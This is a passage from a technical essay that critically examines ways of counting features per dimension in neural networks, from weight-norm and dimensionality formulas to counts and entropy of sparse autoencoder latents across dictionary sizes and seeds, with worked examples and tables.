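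In many networks, a change like this makes no practical difference. If we double one weight matrix in a classifier made of ReLU layers without biases, all later activations and the final scores also double, because ReLU(2z) = 2ReLU(z). The class with the highest score therefore stays the same for every input. Halving the next weight matrix would restore the original scores exactly. But the number of features per dimension calculated from the doubled matrix's ‖W‖² would still be four times as large.

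The toy model's weights can't be rescaled freely in this way, because the same matrix encodes and decodes. If we double the pentagon's weights, a single feature at full strength produces an output of 4 instead of 1, and no later layer can correct the error. Training therefore fixes the scale of W, which makes the Frobenius count meaningful for the toy model. This does not answer the objection for networks whose layers have separate weights.

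Even in the toy model, the scale is only approximately fixed. A network that encodes and decodes with one matrix can remove all of the pentagon's false readings only if its columns have a squared length of 1.447, which gives ‖W‖² = 7.2 for the same five features.

Scaling all the weights by the same factor doesn't change r or Dᵢ. For the doubled pentagon, the numerator of Dᵢ is 4 and the denominator is 10, so Dᵢ is still 0.4. Other changes can alter both r and Dᵢ.

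| Five directions in two dimensions | ‖W‖² | ‖W‖²/m | r | Dᵢ | Sum of Dᵢ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon, columns of length 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Pentagon with columns lengthened to offset a bias of −0.447 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Pentagon with all weights doubled | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Pentagon stretched by two along feature 1 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 4.2 | 0.27 to 0.40 | 1.59 |
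| Triangle plus two perpendicular directions, one of them shared | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.40 | 2 |

Stretching the pentagon is the change of coordinates from the previous section. If the next layer is linear, it can undo the stretch completely, but the stretch still lowers r below 5, and the Dᵢ no longer add up to 2.

The last row shows the earlier arrangement in which two features share a direction. Its values all match those of the ordinary pentagon because Dᵢ, like total overlap, depends only on a sum of squares.

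Guo and colleagues also use a variant of Dᵢ called a leverage score, which measures how many dimensions a feature effectively has after all the columns are set to length 1. Leverage scores show how the features divide the dimensions, but they add up to exactly m in any layer whose feature directions span the space, no matter how many features there are.

### An audit with a missing unit vector

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a recent audit mainly about causal tests of SAE latents, claims that Dᵢ can be high even for a feature the network has dropped. Its example has two dimensions and three columns: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.000001, 0.000001). The network has clearly dropped the third feature, but Bal calculates its dimensionality as 1.0, the value for a feature with a dimension to itself.

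The audit's formula differs from the original in its denominator. Bal divides ‖wᵢ‖² by Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)², while Elhage and colleagues use the unit vector ŵᵢ and divide by Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)². For the third column, ‖wᵢ‖² is 2 × 10⁻¹². Bal's denominator is also about 2 × 10⁻¹², so the ratio is 1. In the original formula, the squared projections of the first two columns are ½ each, so the denominator is about 1 and Dᵢ is about 2 × 10⁻¹², which clearly shows that the feature was dropped.

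In general, Bal's formula gives Dᵢ/‖wᵢ‖² instead of Dᵢ. The two agree for columns of length 1, which explains how the audit's own checks could miss the error. Bal tested the formula on perpendicular features of length 1 and on an antipodal pair, and both versions give the right answers there.

The audit's results suggest that its code used the altered formula too. Bal trained toy networks with 20 dimensions and up to 160 features, and classed a feature as "dedicated" if its dimensionality was above 0.9. For fully dense data, Bal reports that 100% of features were dedicated, even with 160 features. This is impossible under the original formula, because the dimensionalities would add up to at least 144 and their sum can't exceed 20. The altered formula does give this result if WᵀW is a projection matrix. Squaring such a matrix leaves it unchanged, so Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)² equals ‖wᵢ‖² and every feature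 gets a value of exactly 1, whereas the original formula would give an average of 0.125.

The error also seems to explain a surprising finding in the audit. With 160 features and 99% sparsity, Bal found dimensionalities of about 0.08 but squared lengths of about 1.40. Since 0.08 was below the audit's cut-off of 0.1 for sharing, and the columns were too long for the features to have been dropped, Bal proposed a third regime called "diffuse sharing". Multiplying 0.08 by 1.40 to undo the error gives 0.11, which is above the cut-off. It is also close to the 0.125 that each feature would have if 160 features divided 20 dimensions evenly, so this looks like ordinary superposition with eight features per dimension.

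Bal's practical advice to check ‖wᵢ‖² alongside Dᵢ is still sound. If 2,000 features share 20 dimensions evenly, each has a Dᵢ of 0.01, and a cut-off of 0.1 would class them all as missing. The original formula also does fail in a rare case, because a tiny column that is perpendicular to every other column has a Dᵢ of 1. Scherlis and colleagues set Cᵢ to 0 for a column that is exactly zero, and note that Cᵢ approaches 0 from almost every direction as a column shrinks. The exception requires a direction that no other feature uses, which a crowded layer is unlikely to have.

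Weights from an unfinished training run can also look like superposition. Bal's networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions can give each feature its own dimension. At 99% sparsity, the audit still classed about 82% of the features as superposed after 1,500 training steps, but none after 8,000. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly.

### Real layers have no column for each feature

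Computing any of these quantities requires a matrix with one column per feature. But in a trained network, the weight matrix that leads into a layer has one column for each coordinate of the previous layer's activations. A matrix that connects two layers of 2,048 coordinates has 2,048 columns, however many features the layers represent.

Scherlis and colleagues suggest that their definition of capacity should work for any layer of a deeper network, but it assigns each input dimension to one feature. For a layer in the middle of a network, this assumes that each coordinate of the previous layer holds a single feature, which is false under the superposition hypothesis. An SAE's decoder does have one column per latent, but the Frobenius count fails on SAE weights too.

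Researchers have tried to find a substitute for the missing columns. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a set of case studies of neurons in language models, introduced the early idea of looking at each neuron's input weights and bias. The trained pentagons combine longer columns with a negative bias, so a neuron with large input weights and a negative bias may be filtering out interference.

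A large weight and a strongly negative bias can also arise in other ways. A neuron that computes ReLU(10x − 9) has both, but it responds to a single feature and outputs zero when x is below 0.9. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights doesn't change what the network computes, but it quadruples the product of the weight norm and the bias, while their ratio stays the same. Even a reliable sign of filtering would identify neurons that deal with interference, but not how many features cause it.

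Liu and colleagues used tokens as a substitute for features because a model's tokens can be listed. Tokens are the words or fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes text, and its vocabulary of tokens is fixed in advance. The last step of the model multiplies the activations by an output matrix with one row of m numbers for each token. The resulting scores determine the probability of each token coming next. If we treat tokens as features, these rows can stand in for the columns of W, and n is the size of the vocabulary.

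Liu and colleagues analysed the output matrices of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. After setting every row to length 1, they calculated the squared overlap between each pair of rows, which averaged roughly 1/m across the models. From the lengths and overlaps of the rows, they concluded that language models are in strong superposition, meaning that the models represent all the tokens with overlapping directions.

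Part of this conclusion needs no measurement. The smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, or 65 tokens per dimension, and that many nonzero rows must overlap. Measuring the average squared overlap adds little. For random directions it is 1/m, or 0.00130 in 768 dimensions, and the smallest average that 50,000 directions can achieve is 0.00128. A result of "roughly 1/m" is therefore consistent with both random directions and rows that are spread out as well as possible. It is also nearly independent of n, so it would be much the same for a million tokens.

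The lengths of the rows are hard to interpret for a different reason. In the toy model, a length near 1 means the network has learned the feature, because the output has to match the input. An output matrix has no such target. Liu and colleagues consider an idealised case in which the activations point exactly along the row of the correct token. Lengthening the row then always lowers the loss by making the model more confident in that token. They argue that lengths stay limited in practice because many sentences have several plausible next words, and too much confidence in one of them raises the average loss. On this account, a row's length depends partly on how predictable the text is, so the toy model's cut-offs of ½ and 1 have no special meaning for an output matrix.

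Neither lengths nor overlaps are even fixed by the model's predictions. Probabilities depend only on differences between scores. If we add the same vector u to every row, every score changes by the same amount, u·h, and all the probabilities stay as they were. Suppose that the rows are random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions and u is another. Adding u raises the typical squared overlap from 0.0013 to about 0.25, and the lengths grow by about 40%. (In a model that uses the same matrix for its input tokens, the change would also affect the input, so this freedom applies only when the two are separate.)

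Liu and colleagues have a second line of evidence, which comes from how well the models predict text. In their toy models, when all features share the space, the loss falls approximately as 1/m, since interference depends on squared overlaps. They tested the language models on four text collections and fitted the loss with

L = C/mᵅ + a constant,

where the constant depends on the text and the model family. The best fit had α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. Published results for the Chinchilla models, another family, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

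This agrees with the superposition account, but larger models are usually deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how depth contributes to the loss, and Shi and colleagues think the mechanism behind the fit hasn't yet been established. We also can't tell how many features a model has from an exponent near 1. In the toy models, the exponent stayed close to 1 across a wide range of feature frequencies, which is why Liu and colleagues call the scaling robust.

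The largest assumption is that tokens can stand in for features. Tokens are the units in which a model receives and produces text, and its designers fix their number before training. A model may well represent a property such as "this text is in French", but that property has no row in the output matrix, which describes only the last step of the computation. GPT-2's ratio of 65 tokens per dimension depends only on its vocabulary size and width, so an untrained copy would have the same ratio.

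## Can the latents of a sparse autoencoder be counted?

An SAE provides a matrix with one column for each candidate feature, which a trained network's own weights do not. This suggests estimating the number of features per dimension by training an SAE on a layer's activations, running it on a large sample of text, counting the latents that fire at least once, and dividing by m. Researchers call latents that never fire "dead" and the rest "live".

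A single count of live latents means little because the researcher chose K, but counts from SAEs of different sizes could mean more. Suppose a layer represents 5,000 features and every live latent matches exactly one of them. SAEs with 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 latents would use all their latents, while SAEs with 8,000 or 16,000 would use 5,000 and leave the rest dead. If the count stopped growing at 5,000 as K grew, that would be evidence that n is about 5,000.

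Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) conjectured that something like this would happen in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early Anthropic study of SAEs. They suggested that there is an ideal set of features, which an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find, and that smaller dictionaries cover the same set with less specific latents.

### Does the count stop growing?

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They focused on one with K = 4,096. On 100 million examples, 168 of its latents never fired, which leaves 3,928 live latents, or 7.7 per neuron. Another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. Excluding those leaves 7.1 latents per neuron.

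In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method up to a commercial language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which roughly 2%, 35% and 65% were dead. The number of live latents therefore rose from about 1 million to 2.7 million and then to nearly 12 million, with no sign of levelling off, even though the share of latents that were live fell.

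The same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% of the latents were dead (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). They added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss, so the share of dead latents depends partly on the training method. A count could level off because training killed useful latents, or keep growing because training revived latents that a smaller dictionary would not have needed.

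A more recent series comes from image generation. *ELROND* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, trained SAEs on 50,000 gradients for the concept "monster", with 32 latents active on each input:

| K | Live latents | Share of K | Live latents per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% | 0.7 |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% | 1.5 |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% | 3.2 |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% | 4.5 |

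*ELROND* treats most of the added capacity as unused and chooses the smallest dictionary as the most efficient. That is reasonable for its purposes, but the number of live latents still rose by 41% at the last doubling of K, and it grew roughly as the square root of K over the whole range. Someone who measures superposition by live latents per dimension could therefore conclude, depending on K, that there are fewer features than dimensions or more than four times as many.

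The count also depends on sample size. A latent that fires on one token in 100 million has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 100 million tokens, so some latents counted as "dead" would fire in a larger sample.

Even in the ideal case, a count that keeps growing shows only that K hasn't yet reached n. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works this case out. If each feature is either on or off and takes one latent, the best SAE with K latents finds the K most frequent features. If feature frequencies also follow a power law, the loss falls as a power of K. Researchers observe this smooth improvement in practice, so they can't tell from the loss curve when an SAE is about to run out of new features to find. Real latents and features don't match one to one, though, and the mismatch can make the count too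 high or too low.

### Too many latents

The best-known problem is feature splitting. In the smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Three latents responded to it in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more did in a dictionary of 16,384. If the network has a single base64 feature, counting latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary gives three times too many base64 features. In an even larger dictionary, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

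But the network may have three features. One of the three latents fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the last on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit latent also did less to promote another digit as the next token. This makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a digit on its own usually isn't followed by another. The network therefore seems to use the distinction. If so, the small SAE was undercounting and the split corrected the error, but the number of latents is the same under both interpretations.

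Sparsity can also create latents for combinations of features, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller version of that example. Three colours and three shapes make six features, but a large SAE has nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If each picture also had one of three sizes, there would be nine features and 27 combinations. Latents that combine features inflate the count, as does splitting, which divides a feature into narrower cases.

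The third kind of overcounting comes from features that don't fit on a single line. Some properties, such as the day of the week, seem to be arranged in a circle, and a curved shape like this is called a *manifold*. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point. A point at 45 degrees needs two of them at strength 0.707, so its sparsity penalty is 1.414. Adding a latent that points at 45 degrees cuts that penalty to 1. More latents at intermediate angles reduce the penalty further, but by smaller amounts, and Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs could use dozens of latents on one circle before the loss stopped falling. A plane with 24 latents has 12 per dimension, although it represents only one circular property.

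If many latents go to common manifolds, fewer are left for rare features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most frequent feature is active on a fraction of inputs proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold falls as n_i^−β when n_i latents cover it. The optimal SAE puts each additional latent wherever it reduces the total loss most. If every feature is a manifold of this kind, the number D of features that receive at least one latent grows as

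- D ∝ K when α < β;
- D ∝ K^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β < α.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, doubling K increases D by only 62%. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. Even if every latent were live, the number of latents would be more than 30 times the number of features found.

It is unclear whether real SAEs behave like this. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same strength, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05. When they let the strength vary, as it seems to in real networks, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension of the manifold. This is probably because a narrow latent has to subtract a threshold to stay off for neighbouring points, and the threshold it needs depends on the strength. On this more realistic data, a circle would take four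 latents rather than dozens, which is a much smaller error.

The value of α is even less certain. Michaud and colleagues measured how often latents fire in SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The frequencies fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They infer from these slopes that α is roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but in their model the exponent is −(1+α), which implies an α between −0.43 and −0.26. A negative α would put the SAEs in the harmless case, where the number of features found keeps up with K. However, the slopes cover only part of the range, and the frequencies of latents may differ from those of features. An indirect estimate from how language models improve with size gives an α of 0.07 to 0.34, which would be above the β of the hollow spheres.

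Latents that tile a manifold closely should have near neighbours, so comparing their directions is a more direct check. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, few latents did. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97. In the one that Michaud and colleagues examined further, all of these neighbours were dead across more than 250 million tokens. For an image classifier, a larger share of latents had close neighbours, but these may be duplicates, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

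### Too few latents

An SAE can use one latent for two features that usually occur together. For example, suppose two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1 when active. They are active together on 4% of inputs, and each is active alone on 0.1%. A single latent along the sum of their directions reconstructs the joint cases perfectly and leaves a squared error of ½ when only one is active, which averages 0.001 per input. Using a spare latent to separate the pair would reduce the average error by 0.001. Using it for an unrelated feature, also of strength 1 and active on 0.2% of inputs, would reduce the error by 0.002, so the pair stays merged.

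A larger SAE may instead represent the same pair with three latents, one for each feature and one for the combination, which the sparsity penalty again favours. The two features then count as one in a small dictionary and three in a large one.

In feature absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs where both apply. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, in which an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". When the input is "lion", the general latent may stay off. If the "lion" latent's direction includes the "starts with L" direction, the SAE can reconstruct the activations with one latent instead of two.

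Absorption usually makes a latent's meaning misleading without changing the count, since there are still two latents for two features. It lowers the count when specific latents completely replace the general one. If "lion", "lamp", "lemon", "lake" and "ladder" were the only L words in the data, five latents could cover six features, namely the five words and "starts with L". Real text has many rarer L words, so the general latent is still needed to represent their first letter.

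Absorption and splitting may also make a larger dictionary less useful. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. They replaced activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still performed. On the outputs of attention layers, the larger dictionaries gave less consistent results at the same L0. The researchers suggest splitting and absorption as a possible explanation, but we can't tell from a difference in performance which latents are responsible.

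An SAE also misses some features and leaves part of the activations unexplained. The SAE of Bricken and colleagues preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text with 4,096 latents, and 94.5% with 131,072. The remaining gap is hard to convert into a number of missing features, because Bricken and colleagues expect each further gain to require more features than the last. A feature that is active on one token in a million adds almost nothing to the average error, so an SAE with an excellent score could be missing thousands of such features.

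### Do larger dictionaries find more, or redescribe?

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to study the extra latents in a larger SAE. They add a latent from the larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined reconstruction includes it twice. Such a latent has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

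Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classify latents by the cosine similarity between decoder directions. For GPT-2, they treat a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. This cut-off roughly predicts whether adding the latent will help.

They compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on one layer of GPT-2. By this rule, 657 latents in the larger SAE were novel, and the other 879, more than half, overlapped with latents in the smaller one. Doubling the dictionary did capture new information. For example, one novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE had no similar latent, and its squared error was 22% higher on inputs where the novel latent fired than on other inputs. The larger SAE's error was only 13% higher on those inputs.

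The same pattern continued up to 12,288 latents. At each step, adding the novel latents and swapping in the overlapping ones both reduced the error on average, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. But some of the overlapping latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble separate "blue" and "square" latents.

To test whether these latents were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. It described a latent for Albert Einstein as a combination of latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only such descriptions picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with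 20% for guessing.

On this layer, the original dictionary has 64 latents per dimension and the meta-SAE has 3. We can't simply adopt the smaller figure, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, though that is far more than chance (by the formula for random overlaps given earlier, four of 2,304 random directions would explain at most about 8%). The researchers again chose the number of latents, 2,304, themselves. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and advise choosing the size to suit the task. Their evidence comes from two language models and doesn't include SAEs with millions of latents.

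### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Training starts from random weights, so two SAEs of the same size can also learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained both on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximize the total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner when paired by encoder weights as when paired by decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

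Only 42% of the latents were shared across seeds. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and for those with a higher L0, and it increased with longer training.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different seeds, and about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, so about 11,500 are unique to it, which makes about 103,000 across all nine. The latents that recur add at least another 21,000, so the nine SAEs contain more than 120,000 distinct latents by this standard. The share of latents unique to one SAE fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline best. If the share does level off above zero, every new seed would keep adding distinct latents.

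Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but many unshared ones also had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no counterpart in the other run. A single run therefore seems to miss interpretable latents that another run would find. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement between runs, since it becomes more common as L0 falls, while the disagreement grows as L0 rises.

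Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% do. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Unstable latents are rarer here than unshared ones in Pythia partly because the test is easier to pass. It compares only decoder directions, several latents can match the same partner, and each latent has 95 chances to find one.

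The unstable latents mattered less to the network than the stable ones. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable latents more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles. More training reduced the share of unstable latents only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

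The individual directions of the unstable latents varied from run to run, but together these latents covered much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs often use different axes for the same region. They showed that this can happen in a synthetic example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had directions spread throughout the space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane, which were just as real, reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

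### Can we correct the count?

One proposed remedy is to choose the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations. The description is the message needed to send the activations to someone who already has the SAE's decoder. For each input, it specifies which latents are active, how strongly, and a correction for the SAE's error. A very small dictionary needs large corrections, while a very large one needs more bits to identify each active latent.

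Minimizing description length can discourage splitting when a sparsity penalty doesn't. Suppose one latent fires on 10% of inputs, and a larger SAE replaces it with ten latents that fire on 1% each, never together. L0 stays the same, and so does the reconstruction if the new latents all have the original's direction. Recording whether the original latent is on takes an average of 0.47 bits per input, while encoding the ten new latents separately takes 0.81 bits in total.

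Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) developed this idea in *Interpretability as Compression*. They tested it with SAEs on images of handwritten digits, and the shortest description came from SAEs whose latents represented substantial pen strokes rather than whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. This is sensible, but nobody has a true list of features for handwritten digits to compare it with. Bricken and colleagues had tried a related measure on their language model, adding up the information in the SAE and the data. They gave it up because it didn't track how interpretable the latents seemed and could favour SAEs with hundreds of latents active at a time.

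Choosing the dictionary with the shortest description length doesn't always give the right list either. Suppose each picture shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours. The right dictionary has 20 latents, each active on 10% of pictures, and encoding them separately takes 9.4 bits per picture. A dictionary of the 100 combinations takes 8.1 bits, so we would choose the wrong one. We could also count the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. In 768 dimensions, at eight bits per number, the 80 extra directions take about 490,000 bits. The right dictionary then gives the shorter total for up to about 380,000 pictures, but with more pictures the combinations do. The chosen number of latents therefore depends on the amount of data and the precision with which we record the directions, neither of which is a property of the network.

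Nested dictionaries change the training instead. In one design, which Gerasimov and colleagues attribute to Wang and colleagues (2025), the latents have a fixed order, and the SAE has to reconstruct the activations from the early latents alone as well as from all of them. This should discourage absorption, because the early latents have to work without the more specific ones that come later. For example, an early "starts with L" latent should still fire on "lion", even if a later latent represents "lion" specifically. The design made latents more consistent across seeds.

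Gerasimov and colleagues tested a different kind of nesting, in which one SAE must reconstruct well at several values of L0. This reduced the share of unstable latents from 10% to 3% but made reconstruction slightly worse. Neither result shows that the number of latents has come closer to the number of features, and the researcher still picks K.

A third remedy is to count only latents that persist across seeds. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues let us try this for one layer of GPT-2, always with K = 16,384:

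| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable share | Stable latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 13,300 |
| Nested values of L0 | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 11,700 |
| Largest 32 latents kept | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 10,100 |
| Largest 64 latents kept | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 8,600 |
| Largest 80 latents kept | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 8,200 |
| Separate learned threshold for each latent | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 9,900 |

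The network and layer are the same in every row, but the count ranges from 8,200 to 13,300. The two SAEs that explain 90.2% of the variance differ by about 1,700 stable latents. The counts also depend on how similar two directions must be to match. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows them to be up to 46 degrees apart, and a stricter threshold reduces the number of stable latents for every type of SAE.

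Stability depends on the training method as well as the network. If nine latents like "blue square" are the best way to minimise the SAE's loss, every run may produce the same nine, and all of them will be stable even though there are only six features. In the synthetic example, counting only latents that reappear in nearly every run would give too few features, about 80 instead of 100, because it would leave out the 20 in the plane.

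Persistence is more useful for building a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most persistent. After brief training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. Some of the initial latents drifted during training towards directions that rarely appeared in other runs, which suggests that less stable directions also help with reconstruction.

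Counting only latents that have a match in dictionaries of other sizes has a similar problem. By the 0.7 rule, the 657 novel latents in GPT-2's 1,536-latent SAE would fail a test that requires a match in the 768-latent SAE. They include "make sure" and others that carried information the smaller SAE lacked. Requiring a match only in larger dictionaries would avoid rejecting latents for being absent from a smaller one, but "blue square" would pass if two large dictionaries both learned it.

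## What does the entropy of latent activations measure?

A count of live latents gives the same weight to a latent that fires on one token in a million as to one that fires in every sentence. Bereska and colleagues propose weighting each latent by how much the SAE uses it.

### How to calculate F

The calculation starts with an SAE trained on the layer's activations. The researcher runs it on a sample of inputs, adds up each latent's activation over the whole sample, and divides by the total for all latents. If zᵢₛ is the activation of latent i on input s, its share is

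pᵢ = Σₛ zᵢₛ / Σⱼ Σₛ zⱼₛ.

The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of dimensions gives the measure of superposition:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), ψ = F/m.

For example, if three latents have total activations of 50, 30 and 20, their shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 1.03 and F is 2.8, slightly below 3 because the shares are unequal.

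F ranges from 1, when one latent has all the activation, to K, when every latent has the same share, so ψ can't exceed K/m. Bereska and colleagues typically use dictionaries with K = 4m, which limits ψ to 4 no matter how many features the layer represents.

They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference, and call these "virtual neurons". Under this interpretation, a layer with ψ = 1 has just enough neurons to carry its features without interference, and a layer with ψ = 2 would need twice as many.

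### Perplexity and the diversity of a forest

The formula is much older than SAEs. In language modeling, the exponential of an entropy is called perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

Ecologists use the same formula to calculate an effective number of species. If 90% of the trees in a forest are oaks and four other species make up 2.5% each, the effective number is 1.6. The effective rank from earlier is this formula applied to the m eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. F can exceed m because it is computed from K shares instead of m.

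The ecologists' index belongs to a family, the Hill numbers, which differ in how much they discount rare species:

D(q) = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

Setting q = 0 counts every species present. As q approaches 1, the formula approaches F, and q = 2 gives the participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ². For the forest, the three values are 5, 1.6 and 1.2. The forest has five species, and the other two values describe how evenly the trees are spread among them.

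The main difficulty with using F to measure superposition is that F depends on how evenly a layer uses its features, as well as on how many there are. Whether the layer represents more features than it has dimensions depends on their number, not on how evenly it uses them.

### Reasons to weight latents by their use

Bereska and colleagues prefer F to a simple count of latents for two reasons. A dictionary can contain dead latents, whose weights look like those of any other latent, and only activations show that the SAE never uses them. Counting only the latents above some level of activity would require a cut-off, which F does not need. They give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones because most are rarely active. This would happen if 25 latents had 90% of the total activation and the other 975 shared the rest equally.

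Weighting also makes the result less sensitive to sample size. Suppose F is 5,000 and a larger sample reveals 1,000 more latents, which together account for 0.1% of all activation. The count of live latents rises by 1,000, but F rises by only about 32.

This is a drawback because rare features are the ones superposition is supposed to accommodate. If the layer with 1,000 features had 100 dimensions, it would have ten features per dimension and a ψ of 0.5.

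*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) measures the presence and importance of latents separately. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on three layers of the language model Pythia-410M, it counts a latent as alive if it is active more than once in 100,000 opportunities. It measures importance as the mean square of the latent's activation. The importances have a heavy tail, and the paper argues that dropping about 25,000 unimportant latents would do little harm.

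This separation avoids the forest problem, but the SAE's faults still affect the count. On one of the three layers, about 7,400 latents were active at a time in a 1,024-dimensional space, so the SAE for that layer had hardly found a sparse description.

### Three small layers

Three two-dimensional layers show how F can be right, too low or too high. In the first, five features point toward the corners of the pentagon, the SAE has found one latent for each, and each latent has a share of 0.2. F is 5 and ψ is 2.5, the correct number of features per dimension. Bereska and colleagues also use five features in two neurons as an illustration.

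The second layer has the same five directions, but one feature is on for 90% of inputs and each of the others for 2.5%, always at strength 1. The shares are then 0.9 and four times 0.025. The entropy is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 4 × 0.025 ln 0.025 = 0.095 + 0.369 = 0.464,

so F is 1.6 and ψ is 0.8. By the proposed rule, this layer has no superposition, although the SAE has correctly found five features in two dimensions. Bereska and colleagues state that in toy models F ranges from m to n, but here it is below m.

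In the third layer, two features have perpendicular directions, so the layer has no superposition. But the SAE has split each feature into three latents that fire in different contexts, like the base64 latents described earlier. If the SAE uses all six latents equally, F is 6 and ψ is 3.

| Layer with two dimensions | Features | Live latents, D(0) | F, or D(1) | D(2) | ψ | True features per dimension |
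| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon, equal use | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pentagon, shares of 0.9 and 4 × 0.025 | 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Two perpendicular features, each split into three latents | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

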